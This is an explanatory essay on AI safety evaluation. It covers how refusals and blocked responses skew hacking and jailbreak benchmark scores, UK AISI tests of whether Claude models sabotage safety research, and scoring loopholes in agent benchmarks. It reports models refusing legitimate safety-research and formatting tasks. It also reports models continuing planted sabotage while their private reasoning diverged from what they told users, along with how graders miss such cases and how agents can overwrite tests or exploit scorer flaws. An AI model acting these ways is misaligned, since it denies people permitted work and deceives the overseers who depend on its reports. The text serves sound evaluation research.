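B4 and B5 gave hard refusals, openly declining the task. A1, B2 and B3 gave what UK AISI calls "eventual soft refusals", in which a model works on the task for a while and then stops. It may say the task is impossible, ask the user for help, or summarise its progress and make no more tool calls. Unlike the soft refusals that Kirgis and colleagues describe, these often came with long explanations. One of A1's messages begins "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration". B2 thanked the user for taking part and said goodbye. In 20% to 60% of their messages on ten unsolved tasks, B1, B2 and B3 said the task couldn't be solved, asked for more information or gave the user instructions.

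A soft refusal gives some evidence about the model's skill because the model did try, unlike in a hard refusal at the start of an attempt. An agent that gives up is also less useful to an attacker than one that persists. But the researchers thought that different wording in the system prompt and the "continue" messages might have kept the models using their tools, in which case the failures partly reflect the prompts.

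The model A1 explained that it had no access to the program files it needed, which could be a fault in the environment, a deliberate part of the task or a mistake by A1. In one sample prompt, the agent is told that it can't access the target's files directly, although the prompt also points to a copy of the source code. Someone has to compare the transcript with the task to classify such an attempt, whereas a text search will find most hard refusals.

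### Why dropping the refusals doesn't restore the missing results

The obvious way to correct for B4's 213 refusals is to exclude them. Suppose B4 had solved 142 of its 710 attempts (an invented number). Its success rate would be 20% with refusals counted as failures and 29% (142 of 497) with them excluded. If B4 could have solved every task it refused, the rate would be 50% (355 of 710).

The 29% describes only the attempts that B4 accepted, and the refused attempts may well have been different. B4 may have refused the tasks that looked most like real attacks, which could be harder or easier than the rest. If the refusals were concentrated on 21 tasks, dropping the refused attempts would also give B4 a shorter test than the other eight models had.

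Benchmarks from 2026 show how large the effect can be. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,632 items that involved predicting how a software environment would respond to an action. Although the benchmark doesn't test hacking, Anthropic's filters blocked many of the requests to four Claude models, nearly always on cybersecurity grounds. The last column below shows the best case, in which the model passes every item it refused.

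| Model | Items refused | Score with refusals as failures | Score with refusals dropped | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 675 | 26.35% | 44.93% | 67.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,044 | 15.93% | 44.22% | 79.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 668 | 21.63% | 36.62% | 62.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,309 | 7.29% | 36.84% | 87.5% |

Fable 5.1 scores three times as high as Fable 5 under the first rule, and the two are level under the second. Saban and colleagues use the first rule because a simulator that won't respond is useless to someone who needs one, which is reasonable for a measure of usefulness. They warn that the rates in the fourth column depend on which items each model answered and can't be compared with other models' scores. Opus 5.5, for example, refused 56% of the coding items but only 16% of the game items. Dropping its refusals therefore gives more weight to games, where the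 20 models as a group did best.

A more extreme case comes from Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran each challenge three times, for 117 attempts per model in most cases. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 attempts and solved the other 11, for a score of 9.4%. Dropping the refusals would raise its score to 100%, above the 94.1% of GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of how well Sol can hack. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts before making any tool calls and scored 0%, so dropping its refusals would leave no attempts to score. Kassianik and colleagues attribute its result to a policy filter and don't treat it as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

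*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of agents on biosecurity work, calculates the refusal rate over all attempts and the pass rate over only the runs that returned a valid decision. Readers who have both denominators can see that the pass rate covers only part of the test. The refusal rate still depends on a less obvious choice to count runs that produced no output as "not blocked".

None of these methods shows what B4 would have done on the tasks it refused. To find that out, the evaluator needs to get the model to attempt those tasks, perhaps by using a different prompt or a version of the model with fewer safeguards. UK AISI didn't report such a rerun and said only that B4 "may have achieved a much higher pass rate".

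### Testing whether models sabotage safety research

In its sabotage tests, UK AISI gives a model an opportunity to misbehave and observes what it does. The model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, where it could secretly sabotage AI safety research. UK AISI published two such studies in April 2026, with different models.

The earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A preliminary post, UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, had covered only the three Claude models. The later study, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, covers pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, along with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

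| | Earlier study | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 Preview, GPT-5 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 |
| Scenarios | Five sets, built from four factors | 297 |
| Unprompted sabotage | No confirmed cases | None found |
| Refusals | Frequent for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview | Near zero for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 |

Souly and colleagues built their test on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one language model tests another. The evaluator, Sonnet 4.5, reads a scenario description, plays the user and invents the tools' output. The model under test sees what looks like a coding assistant's ordinary environment. Its task might be to write training data that makes another model less inclined to protect itself, or to choose a monitor for real traffic. The researchers varied the goal of the research, the method, whether the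 work would change the tested model itself, and whether that model worked alone or with a user. Sabotage would mean deliberately doing the task badly, so that the other model changed less than intended or ended up closer to the tested model's own values.

Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview often refused to take part. They objected to the direction of the research (arguing, for instance, that a model should be able to report wrongdoing), to being involved in their own training, or to making broad changes without human approval. The goal of the research had the largest effect, with both models refusing safety-related tasks much more often than general ones. Whether the work targeted the model itself made no overall difference. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused far less often. Sonnet 4.5 also refused outside the test, when a researcher asked it to help format text describing the report's scenarios.

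These refusals are hard to count because the evaluator can rewind the conversation and try another approach, so one attempt may have several branches. If a model refuses in the first two branches and does the task in the third, its refusal rate is 0% on the last branch, 100% if a refusal on any branch counts, and 67% as an average across branches. Souly and colleagues measure all three. The last-branch rate mainly shows whether the evaluator eventually found an approach that worked, so it can be low even when the model refused often.

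B4's behaviour recurred in the scenarios where the model worked alone. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview often called the tool for signalling that they had finished without attempting the task. Here the researchers had prepared for it. A grader checked whether the model had made an attempt, and the evaluator sent it notices to continue. The evaluator had to send at least five notices before it could rewind. After two or three, the models sometimes reconsidered whether the task was harmful and went ahead. A run that a simpler harness would have ended as a refusal could therefore still produce evidence about sabotage.

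### Why false alarms dominate when sabotage is rare

In both studies, a language model read the transcripts and flagged some for possible sabotage. Researchers checked the flags and attributed them to mistakes by that model. In the flagged transcripts from the earlier study, the tested model had usually done something less than ideal and given a reasonable justification for it.

This is to be expected even from a good grader. Suppose a model does 300 tasks without sabotaging any, and the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless attempts. On average, the grader will raise about three false flags, and the chance that it raises none is about 5%. As real sabotage becomes more common, a smaller share of the flags are false. The table assumes that the grader also catches 90% of real cases.

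| True rate of sabotage | Expected correct flags in 300 attempts | Expected false flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 3.0 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 3.0 | 8% |
| 1% | 2.7 | 3.0 | 48% |
| 5% | 13.5 | 2.9 | 83% |

If p is the true rate of sabotage, s the share of real cases that the grader catches and f the share of harmless attempts that it flags, the share of flags that are correct is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). When p is much smaller than f, most flags are false, however sensitive the grader is. A report that published the raw flag rate would wrongly imply that this model sabotages 1% of its work, because the flags are mostly the grader's errors.

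Branching raises the false-alarm rate further, because an attempt in the earlier study counts as flagged if the grader flagged any of its branches. With three branches and an independent 1% false-alarm rate on each, the grader would flag about 3% of harmless attempts, or nine in 300.

A person can read nine transcripts, so human review removes false alarms with little effort. It doesn't find sabotage that the grader missed, because nobody routinely reviews transcripts the grader didn't flag. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that the grader was hard to tune without any confirmed cases of sabotage. The lack of examples also makes it hard to estimate how many cases the grader would miss, and a grader that missed every case would still have led to a finding of no sabotage.

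The researchers found "no instances" according to the report's summary, and "no confirmed instances" according to the abstract by Souly and colleagues. The second wording is safer. The main text describes the flagged cases as false positives, but people reviewed only a subset of them, according to the caption to the chart of flags, and the researchers don't completely rule out that some of the behaviour was attempted sabotage. They also couldn't read GPT-5's full reasoning, though they could read the Claude models', so the result for GPT-5 has weaker support.

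The later study also tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. UK AISI had a separate model produce the beginning of a sabotage attempt, then gave that history to the tested model. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. These figures don't contradict the finding of no unprompted sabotage, because the tested models didn't start the sabotage themselves. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage after a history that included reasoning about it, its private reasoning disagreed with what it told the user in 65% of cases. A grader that read only the messages to the user could easily have missed some of those cases, so graders may need to see the private reasoning too.

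### What a refusal shows in a sabotage test

Unlike B4's refusals in the hacking study, a refusal in the sabotage studies answers the study's narrow question. The model did not secretly spoil the work, because it openly declined to do it. The research still doesn't get done, which harms the company, but the staff know that and can give the job to someone else.

The completion tool makes the boundary between refusal and sabotage less clear. A model that calls it and explains that it won't do the task is refusing. If the model instead reports the task as finished without having done anything, a user may believe the research is complete, which is much closer to sabotage. The tool call is the same in both cases, so counting calls can't distinguish them.

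*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) tests whether agents refuse hacking tasks when they come across signs that the target is a live system. Refusing is the good result. Most models noticed the signs but almost never refused. Two weaker models, Nova 2 Lite and Nemotron Super 120B, showed little awareness of the signs, which the paper attributes to their limited ability as agents. If a model like that fails to carry out an attack, the failure isn't a refusal or evidence of good judgement.

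A refusal in the sabotage test also doesn't show that the model would have done honest work, because a model that refuses never has the chance to tamper with the training data or pick a useless monitor. Suppose a model refuses 120 of 300 scenarios and completes the other 180 without sabotage. Its sabotage rate is 0% whether or not the denominator includes the refusals, so the rate doesn't show that 40% of the scenarios never tested the behaviour.

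Those 120 scenarios are unlikely to be typical. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview refused most often when they objected to the research, which is presumably also when a model has the strongest reason to sabotage it. The test therefore lost evidence where it was most needed. The researchers had tried to prevent refusals by instructing the evaluator, in most scenarios, to draw the model into sabotage but make sure it did "not refuse the task outright".

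The later study has less of this problem because Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 hardly ever refused, so its finding of no unprompted sabotage covers nearly all of their scenarios. UK AISI also cautions that all four models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked, and that they may have behaved better as a result.

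## Blocked, empty and ungraded responses in jailbreak testing tools

UK AISI's researchers read transcripts to work out what refusals meant. Jailbreak testing tools have to interpret refusals automatically, thousands of times in a run. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to produce something its safeguards should prevent. The main figure these tools report is the attack success rate.

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write the rate as a fraction of N prompts:

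ASR(E) = (1/N) × Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is a prompt, M(xᵢ) is the model's reply, and E is the scorer, which returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. The rate therefore depends on the scorer as well as the model. The formula requires a reply to every prompt and a score of 0 or 1 for every reply, so each tool needs its own rule for attempts without a score.

Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* lists three choices that research groups make differently: what counts as an attempt, what counts as a success, and which prompts to test. The company, which makes a testing tool of the same name, says these choices can change the reported rate by 50 percentage points or more.

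### What garak and PyRIT record

garak is an open-source scanner that tests language models for vulnerabilities. It calls its scorers "detectors", and a detector gives each reply a number from 0 to 1 or returns `None`. garak's *Reporting* describes these "nones" as unscoreable outputs. garak leaves them out of `total_evaluated`, the denominator, but lists them beside it. If no reply to one type of harmful request can be scored, the report shows 0/0 and an empty score instead of a rate of 0%.

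In garak's breakdown by type of request, `total_evaluated` counts detector judgements, so 100 replies scored by two detectors give a total of 200. If one detector can't score 40 of the replies, the total is 160, even though the other detector scored all 100. A `None` result doesn't always indicate a fault, because some of garak's detectors for multi-turn attacks return it on purpose for the intermediate turns.

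garak also reports hit@k, its equivalent of Inspect's `pass_at(k)`, in which one harmful reply among k counts as a successful attack. A model that gives one harmful reply in five to every prompt has a pooled attack success rate of 20% and a hit@5 of 100%. garak leaves a prompt out of the hit@k figure if it has fewer than k scoreable replies. Suppose a prompt gets five replies, of which two are harmful and three are unscoreable. The prompt is missing from hit@3, although the attack clearly worked.

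PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit, has more explicit rules for failures. If a provider's filter blocks a response, PyRIT stores it with the error type `blocked`. The scorer described in Microsoft's *Refusal Scorer* then counts it as a refusal without using a grader. Under Microsoft's *Exception Handling Guidelines*, developers should retry a few times after a missing response, a rate-limit error or scorer output that isn't valid JSON (a structured text format), then raise an exception that the attack code can handle.

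Microsoft's code for PyRIT defines three outcomes for an attack: success, failure and undetermined. DefectDojo, a platform that imports the results of security tools, lists a fourth, "error", for rate limits and timeouts, probably because it describes a different version of PyRIT. DefectDojo doesn't import PyRIT's failures, since a failed attack means the target resisted it. Its users get a list of problems to investigate, but they can't calculate an attack success rate from it because most of the denominator is missing.

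| Event | garak | PyRIT | promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Undocumented | "Error", according to DefectDojo | Not checked |
| Empty response | Undocumented | Retry, then exception | Not checked |
| Response blocked by a provider's filter | Undocumented | Stored as `blocked`, scored as a refusal | Not checked |
| Grader output that the scorer can't parse | Undocumented | Retry, then exception | Not checked |

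"Undocumented" means that garak's reference pages on reporting, attempts and detectors don't specify the outcome. garak's *attempt* page describes a place for each detector's score on each reply, but doesn't specify which failures leave that place empty. "Not checked" means that the comparison doesn't cover how promptfoo handles these events.

PyRIT's labels can also mislead people. According to Microsoft, a higher layer of the software can still count five unanswered requests in a row as a "success". This seems to mean that the retry layer finished normally, not that the attack worked. The reference entry for `InvalidJsonException`, the exception for malformed JSON, describes it as an exception for "blocked content errors". This is probably a copying mistake, since Microsoft gives the default message as "Invalid JSON Response", but an analyst who relied on the description would count unreadable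 grades as filter blocks.

For the last step, calculating statistics, Microsoft provides a function that summarises a list of PyRIT attacks. It raises an error if the list is empty, so a run with no results can't produce a perfect score. The function's description doesn't specify whether undetermined attacks are included in the denominator.

### Tools that report errors separately

RAMPART, a Microsoft framework for writing safety tests of AI agents, labels each result safe, unsafe, undetermined or error. Microsoft's *Results and Reporting* defines the attack success rate as unsafe results divided by all results except errors, and the safety pass rate as safe results divided by the same number. Undetermined results therefore appear to count in both denominators.

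If a RAMPART run has 10 unsafe results, 60 safe ones, 20 undetermined ones and 10 errors, the attack success rate excluding errors is 10/90, or 11%, and the safety pass rate is 60/90, or 67%. A reader who saw only the pass rate might conclude that a third of the attacks worked, but 20 of those 30 results were undetermined.

Strands Agents, a toolkit for building and testing agents, also excludes errors and prints the number excluded beside the rate. Strands Agents' *Reading the report* defines errors unusually broadly, including cases in which the attacker, itself a language model, declined to act as one. These cases don't show whether the target would have resisted a proper attack.

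The `passed` field, however, combines errors with passes. Strands Agents sets it to `True` for every errored attack and warns developers to read `state` instead. In the documentation's example of six attacks, three succeed, two fail and one ends in an error. The report leaves out the error and gives an attack success rate of 3/5, or 60%. A script that counted the `passed` field would find three passes in six and report 50%.

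The report's summary for each test case can also hide an error. In the same example, one attack method scores 0.20 against a case, below the threshold for a breach, and a second method errors. The case's overall result is still "ok", because Strands Agents marks a case as an error only if every method errored. In an earlier example, where both methods ran on the same case without errors, the second one succeeded.

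Palo Alto Networks' commercial red-teaming service also leaves out errors. Its *AI Red Teaming using Custom Prompt Sets Report* bases the rate only on attacks that yield a "valid response". That rule is clear enough for timeouts, but someone still has to decide whether a filter's refusal is a valid response.

### What a filter block says about the product and the model

Services report filter blocks to testing tools in different ways. When a prompt triggers the filter on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted service for OpenAI models, the service returns the status code "400 Bad Request", according to Microsoft. Other services often return the usual success code, with a flag in the response body showing that the filter was triggered. Palo Alto Networks' *Error Signals* has developers convert such flags into a record marked "filtered", which the platform doesn't retry. A tool that checked only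 status codes could discard the Azure block as an error and send a flagged response from another service to the scorer as if it were the model's answer.

A developer testing a finished product has a good reason to count a block as safe, because the user asked for something harmful and didn't get it. The filter is part of the product, and a real attacker would also have to get past it. Dropping blocked attempts would leave a working safeguard out of the score.

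The argument against counting a block as a refusal is that a block is weak evidence of how the model behaves. If the filter stopped the prompt, the model may never have seen it. If the filter stopped the reply, the model had already written text the filter flagged as harmful, which suggests the model complied. PyRIT's refusal scorer gives a blocked response the same value as a refusal by the model. That is reasonable for testing the service, but the result may not hold if someone gets past the filter or runs the model without it.

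Suppose a tool sends 500 harmful prompts to a filtered model. The filter blocks 300 exchanges, the model refuses 150 and the user receives 50 harmful answers.

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a harmful answer reach the user? | 50 / 500 | 10% |
| How often does the filter step in? | 300 / 500 | 60% |
| How often does the model comply when the filter doesn't step in? | 50 / 200 | 25% |
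| How often would the model comply with no filter? | Between 50 / 500 and 350 / 500 | 10% to 70% |

Evaluators can answer the question in the first row by counting blocked responses as safe. If they drop blocked responses instead, they can answer the question in the third row, but only for the prompts that got through the filter, which are probably the less blatant ones. Answering the question in the last row requires rerunning the test with the filter off.

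The 10% is an incomplete measure even of the product, because a filter that blocked every message would score a perfect 0%. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should always test safety together with overrefusal, the rejection of harmless requests.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, want AI companies to publish results from both before and after they add safeguards. They tested four then-current models, first on chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger safety filters, then on dangerous requests built from the same questions. OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all complied with fewer than 15% of the dangerous requests, but their accuracy on the mild questions ranged from 45% for Gemini to between 70% and 75% for o1. If someone got past the safeguards, o1 would probably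 be the most useful of the three, which the compliance rates alone don't show.

GPT-4o had about the same knowledge as o1 and complied with half of the dangerous requests. Bowen and colleagues didn't have access to any model without its safeguards, so they used the mild questions as a substitute for the test they recommend. Their "mitigations" also include more than filters. A model with its filter off may still refuse because of its training.

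Filters can also interfere with the grader. A grader has to read the harmful prompt, so the provider's filter may reject the grading request even when the tested agent responded safely. Like Inspect, DataRobot's refusal test doesn't count a grader's failure against the agent. It marks the attempt inconclusive instead of giving it a 0, the score for an unsafe response.

### Refusal keywords and grading rubrics

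The scoring method that takes the least compute is to search the reply for refusal phrases. The `MitigationBypass` detector in garak records a hit, meaning a successful attack, unless the reply contains a phrase from a list taken from old ChatGPT refusals. It therefore also records a hit when a model refuses in words that aren't on the list. An empty reply contains no refusal phrase either, so it would presumably count as a hit if garak passed it to this detector.

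Keyword lists can also produce the opposite mistake. The list in *Source code for panda_guard.role.judges.rule_based*, from another jailbreak testing tool, PandaGuard, includes "illegal", "unethical", "OpenAI" and "Hello!". A reply could describe a crime in detail and still match the list because it mentions that the crime is illegal. A scorer that treated every match as a refusal would mark that reply as safe.

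A higher hit rate can mean more refusals or fewer, depending on the detector. In garak, the `Prefixes` detector records a hit when a reply starts with a common refusal phrase, so its hit rate rises as the model refuses more, whereas the rate from `MitigationBypass` falls.

A grader with a rubric judges meaning instead of matching words, so its verdict depends on the rubric's criteria. garak offers one grader that checks whether the model refused and another that checks whether the reply contains harmful content that achieves the attacker's goal. Under the second grader's criteria, a reply of "Sure" with nothing harmful after it is safe. The table shows the verdicts to expect if each grader follows its instructions.

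| Reply | Keyword list | "Did the model refuse?" | "Is there harmful content?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in familiar words | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Refusal in unfamiliar words | Harmful | Safe | Safe |
| "Sure", then nothing useful | Harmful | Probably harmful | Safe |
| Warning, then harmful content | Safe if the warning contains a listed phrase | Probably harmful | Harmful |

A small change in a scorer's instructions can change whether an off-topic reply counts as a refusal. In an example from Microsoft, someone asks how renewable energy works and the model replies with a guacamole recipe. PyRIT's refusal scorer counts this as a refusal if it is given the user's goal. In the example without that goal, a scorer with different instructions doesn't count the reply as a refusal.

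### Partial compliance and graded scores

A yes/no verdict groups a vague half-answer with either refusals or complete instructions. The best-known early alternative is StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark whose grader rates how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. An opening warning doesn't cancel the harmful content after it, and an answer that sounds willing but is useless gets a low score.

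Later tools use graded scores but keep the yes/no verdict. In Strands Agents, a grader scores each attack from 0 to 1, and the attack counts as a breach if its score reaches a threshold. *Scoring attacks*, from Strands Agents, gives the default threshold as 0.3, which users can raise to flag only substantial compromise. The example report contains six scores: 0.95, 0.82, 0.70, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

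| Threshold | Breaches | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 2 of 6 | 33% |

Publishing the average score avoids the need for a threshold but doesn't show how the scores are distributed. Ten replies that each score 0.1 have the same average as one complete set of harmful instructions and nine refusals. With a threshold of 0.3, the attack success rate would be 0% in the first case and 10% in the second. Publishing the individual scores would let readers apply their own threshold.

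Microsoft found that some PyRIT scorers that rate severity on a multi-point scale tended to give high scores to refusals that repeated the dangerous request, apparently because the dangerous subject was still in the text. Its solution is to use one grader to detect refusals and another to rate severity. This makes each grader's job simpler, but if the refusal detector mistakes a harmful reply for a refusal, that reply might not be rated for severity.

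Beyer and colleagues report that researchers have come to define a successful jailbreak more strictly and precisely. They welcome the change, but it means a newer paper could report a lower jailbreak success rate because its definition is stricter, even if the model is no safer.

### The same replies with a different scorer

*When Scanners Lie*, published in March 2026, measured how much the scorer alone can affect results. Erez and colleagues ran 25 of garak's attack categories against Mistral-Small, Cohere's Command A and GPT-5-mini, with the models set to vary their replies as little as possible. Three runs per model, with up to 100 prompts per category, produced about 23,000 prompt-reply pairs. They scored the same pairs with garak's default scorer for each category, usually a fixed rule, and with the language model Grok-4.1, using a general rubric for attack success.

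The scorers disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in the Misleading category.

These percentages don't show how far the attack success rate moved, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. If one scorer flags only the first 50 of 100 replies and the other flags only the last 50, they disagree on every reply and both report 50%. The two rates can differ by at most the disagreement rate. In the Misleading category, the second scorer reversed nearly every verdict, so a 10% success rate under the default scorer would have become roughly 90%.

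To estimate which scorer was right, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, judge the replies in the 22 categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. On average, the default scorers agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 89% of the time, but agreement varied widely between categories.

| Category | Default scorer's agreement with GPT-5.2 | Grok-4.1's agreement with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
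| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Topic | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Leak Replay | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| TAP | 82.1% | 74.6% |

The paper calls this agreement "accuracy", which is too strong a word because GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1 are both language models working from a general rubric, and they may share mistakes that a fixed rule would avoid. The paper's first author labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them, which is some evidence for trusting it. In the other 14 cases, GPT-5.2 reported ten successful attacks that he had rejected and missed four that he had accepted. These labels come from one person who helped design the study, but the disagreement is far too small to explain why the default scorer matches GPT-5.2 on 2% of replies.

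In four of the 22 categories, the default scorer did better than Grok-4.1. Replacing the default in 17 categories raised overall agreement to 89.9%. Agreement was slightly lower, at 89.3%, with the default replaced in all 22. A majority vote of Grok-4.1, GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4 reached 88.1%, a little below Grok-4.1 alone, because the two weaker graders could outvote the best one. Cost isn't much of an obstacle, since using Grok-4.1 throughout added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15.

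Erez and colleagues also draw an error bar around each attack success rate, based on how often Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed in that category. They report a maximum of ±33%, but the 59.5% agreement in the Topic category would imply ±40.5% by their formula. Either figure is large enough to change how safe a model looks. The bars are conservative because they allow for the possibility that every disagreement could push the rate in the same direction.

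### When the scorer's bias depends on the model

A grader can get the ranking of models wrong if it inflates some models' attack success rates more than others'. Beyer and colleagues found that the bias does vary. They compared two widely used graders, one from the jailbreak benchmark HarmBench and one from StrongREJECT, on 5,269,564 replies. The difference between the graders' rates reached 25% for particular attacks and 24% across models, even though the models in that comparison were all versions of Mistral 7B. If a grader reports 50% for a model with a true rate of 30%, that model will look worse than one whose rate is correctly reported as 40%.

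A larger test narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove any bias in the scorer. With 150 prompts and 75 successful attacks, Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. Ten times as many prompts would narrow it to roughly 47.5% to 52.5%. garak adjusts its confidence intervals for a detector's errors if someone has measured them, and otherwise treats the detector as perfect. According to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, some detectors have never been tested against labelled replies, so garak may report a narrow interval for a detector of unknown quality.

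Repeated attempts produce more false alarms, as branching did in UK AISI's sabotage tests. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a model that never gives a harmful answer still has a 45% chance of a recorded jailbreak after 60 attempts at a prompt. Beyer and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report single-attempt and repeated-attempt attacks separately and to check apparent successes by hand.

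The length of the reply can also affect its grade. Beyer and colleagues found no common standard for how much text the model should write or the grader should read, and they recommend judging the full reply. In *When Scanners Lie*, the models could write at most 512 tokens, a few hundred words. If a model began with a long warning and would have reached the harmful part only after that limit, the scorers would have seen only the warning.

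Shared software can remove some of these differences. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) combines twelve attacks and seven datasets in one toolbox, produces repeatable results, and has a companion package for grading. If researchers use the same grader, its errors stay the same from paper to paper, but those errors can still favour one model over another.

Beyer and colleagues acknowledge the case for continuing to use imperfect graders. People can't read millions of replies, language is ambiguous, and research in other fields has advanced despite flawed measures. They recommend reporting results from several graders and having a person check about 100 replies whenever a new attack or defence might confuse the graders. A check of that size would expose a grader that is wrong a quarter of the time, but it can't rule out small error rates. Even if all 100 verdicts were correct, the error rate could still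 be as high as about 3%.

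## Benchmarks that count their own faults as the model's results

In autumn 2024, government AI safety institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore gave one model the same mathematics test and got scores more than five percentage points apart. The test, GSM8K, consists of school-level word problems with numerical answers. The scorer only had to find a number in each reply and compare it with the correct answer, without judging whether the reply was harmful.

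The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from November 2024, is the official account of a joint testing trial on Meta's open model Llama-3.1 405B. The US, UK and Singapore institutes all gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering. Singapore got 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%, although the US and Singapore used the same eight examples.

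The institutes then exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to output parsing, the step that extracts the answer from the reply, and to limits on the length of replies. After they debugged the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The account lists no change in the other two scores.

Either setting can cause a right answer to be scored as wrong. A model that reasons step by step usually gives its answer last, so if it reaches the length limit first, the reply contains no answer. A parser can also pick the wrong number. One that takes the last number in the reply, for example, will read "18 eggs, enough for 3 days" as 3 instead of 18. The Network doesn't separate the two effects.

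Singapore's share of answers marked wrong fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so the test caused more than 60% of the model's apparent mistakes, or about 83 questions in GSM8K's standard 1,319-question test set. An error margin wouldn't have revealed the problem. The US and UK margins, ±0.5 and ±0.6 points, match one standard error for a test of this size, so they cover only chance variation in which questions the test includes.

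This fault lowers the score. That does little harm on a school mathematics test, and in this case two other institutes had results for comparison. An evaluator working alone on questions about dangerous chemistry might have accepted the lower score and concluded that the model knew less than it did.

Some disagreements in the exercise had causes other than bugs. On SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension test, scores ranged from 73.3 for the UK to 82.7 for the US because the institutes had deliberately written different prompts. The US had spent extra time tuning its prompt and let the model reason before answering. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the Network's third exercise, which moved on to agents. Agents interact with tools, websites and simulated customers, any of which can fail.

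### An agent that passes by doing nothing

τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark introduced earlier, has an airline section and a retail section. As *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes it, each task gives a simulated customer a persona and a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight. The agent talks to the customer and can change bookings in a database. To decide whether the agent succeeded, the scorer mainly compares the final database with the expected one.

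Some tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer may want to change a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the rules and decline, so the expected database is the original one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returns empty responses also leaves the database unchanged, and so passes every impossible task. This gives it 6% on the retail section and 38% on the airline section, where an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

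A harness that scores failed attempts instead of setting them aside could produce the same result by accident. Suppose the model's provider is down and every reply comes back empty. The model would get a perfect score on a harmful-response test that counts missing verdicts as safe, and 38% on τ-bench Airline, which looks like an ordinary score. If the outage hit only some attempts, at random, the GPT-4o agent's expected score would rise slightly, because an empty attempt passes more often than a real one.

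The fault raises the score, and it matters most if someone treats the impossible tasks as a safety test. These tasks test whether an agent follows company policy when a customer wants an exception. An agent that does nothing, and has never read the policy, gets full marks for compliance.

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten benchmarks. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant skill or fail despite having it, and seven had scoring that didn't reliably detect success. They also used the checklist to revise an eleventh, CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. The table gives their estimates of how much some of the faults changed scores.

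| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena (using websites) | Loose text matching, and a grader that accepts an empty reply when the expected answer is "N/A" | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| KernelBench (writing code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agent can overwrite the tests that check its work | Up to 100% with nothing solved |
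| OSWorld, Chrome section (using a browser) | Websites changed after release, breaking 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |
| CVE-Bench (hacking websites) | Scorer looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | 32.5 points too high |

In CVE-Bench, one type of attack makes a database pause by sending it a SLEEP command, then infers the contents from the delay. The scorer counted the attack as successful if the word SLEEP appeared in the database log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query. The inflated score makes a model look more dangerous than it is, and it can also hide real progress between models. If an older model already gets a high score through the loophole, a newer model that can actually carry out the attack may score little better.

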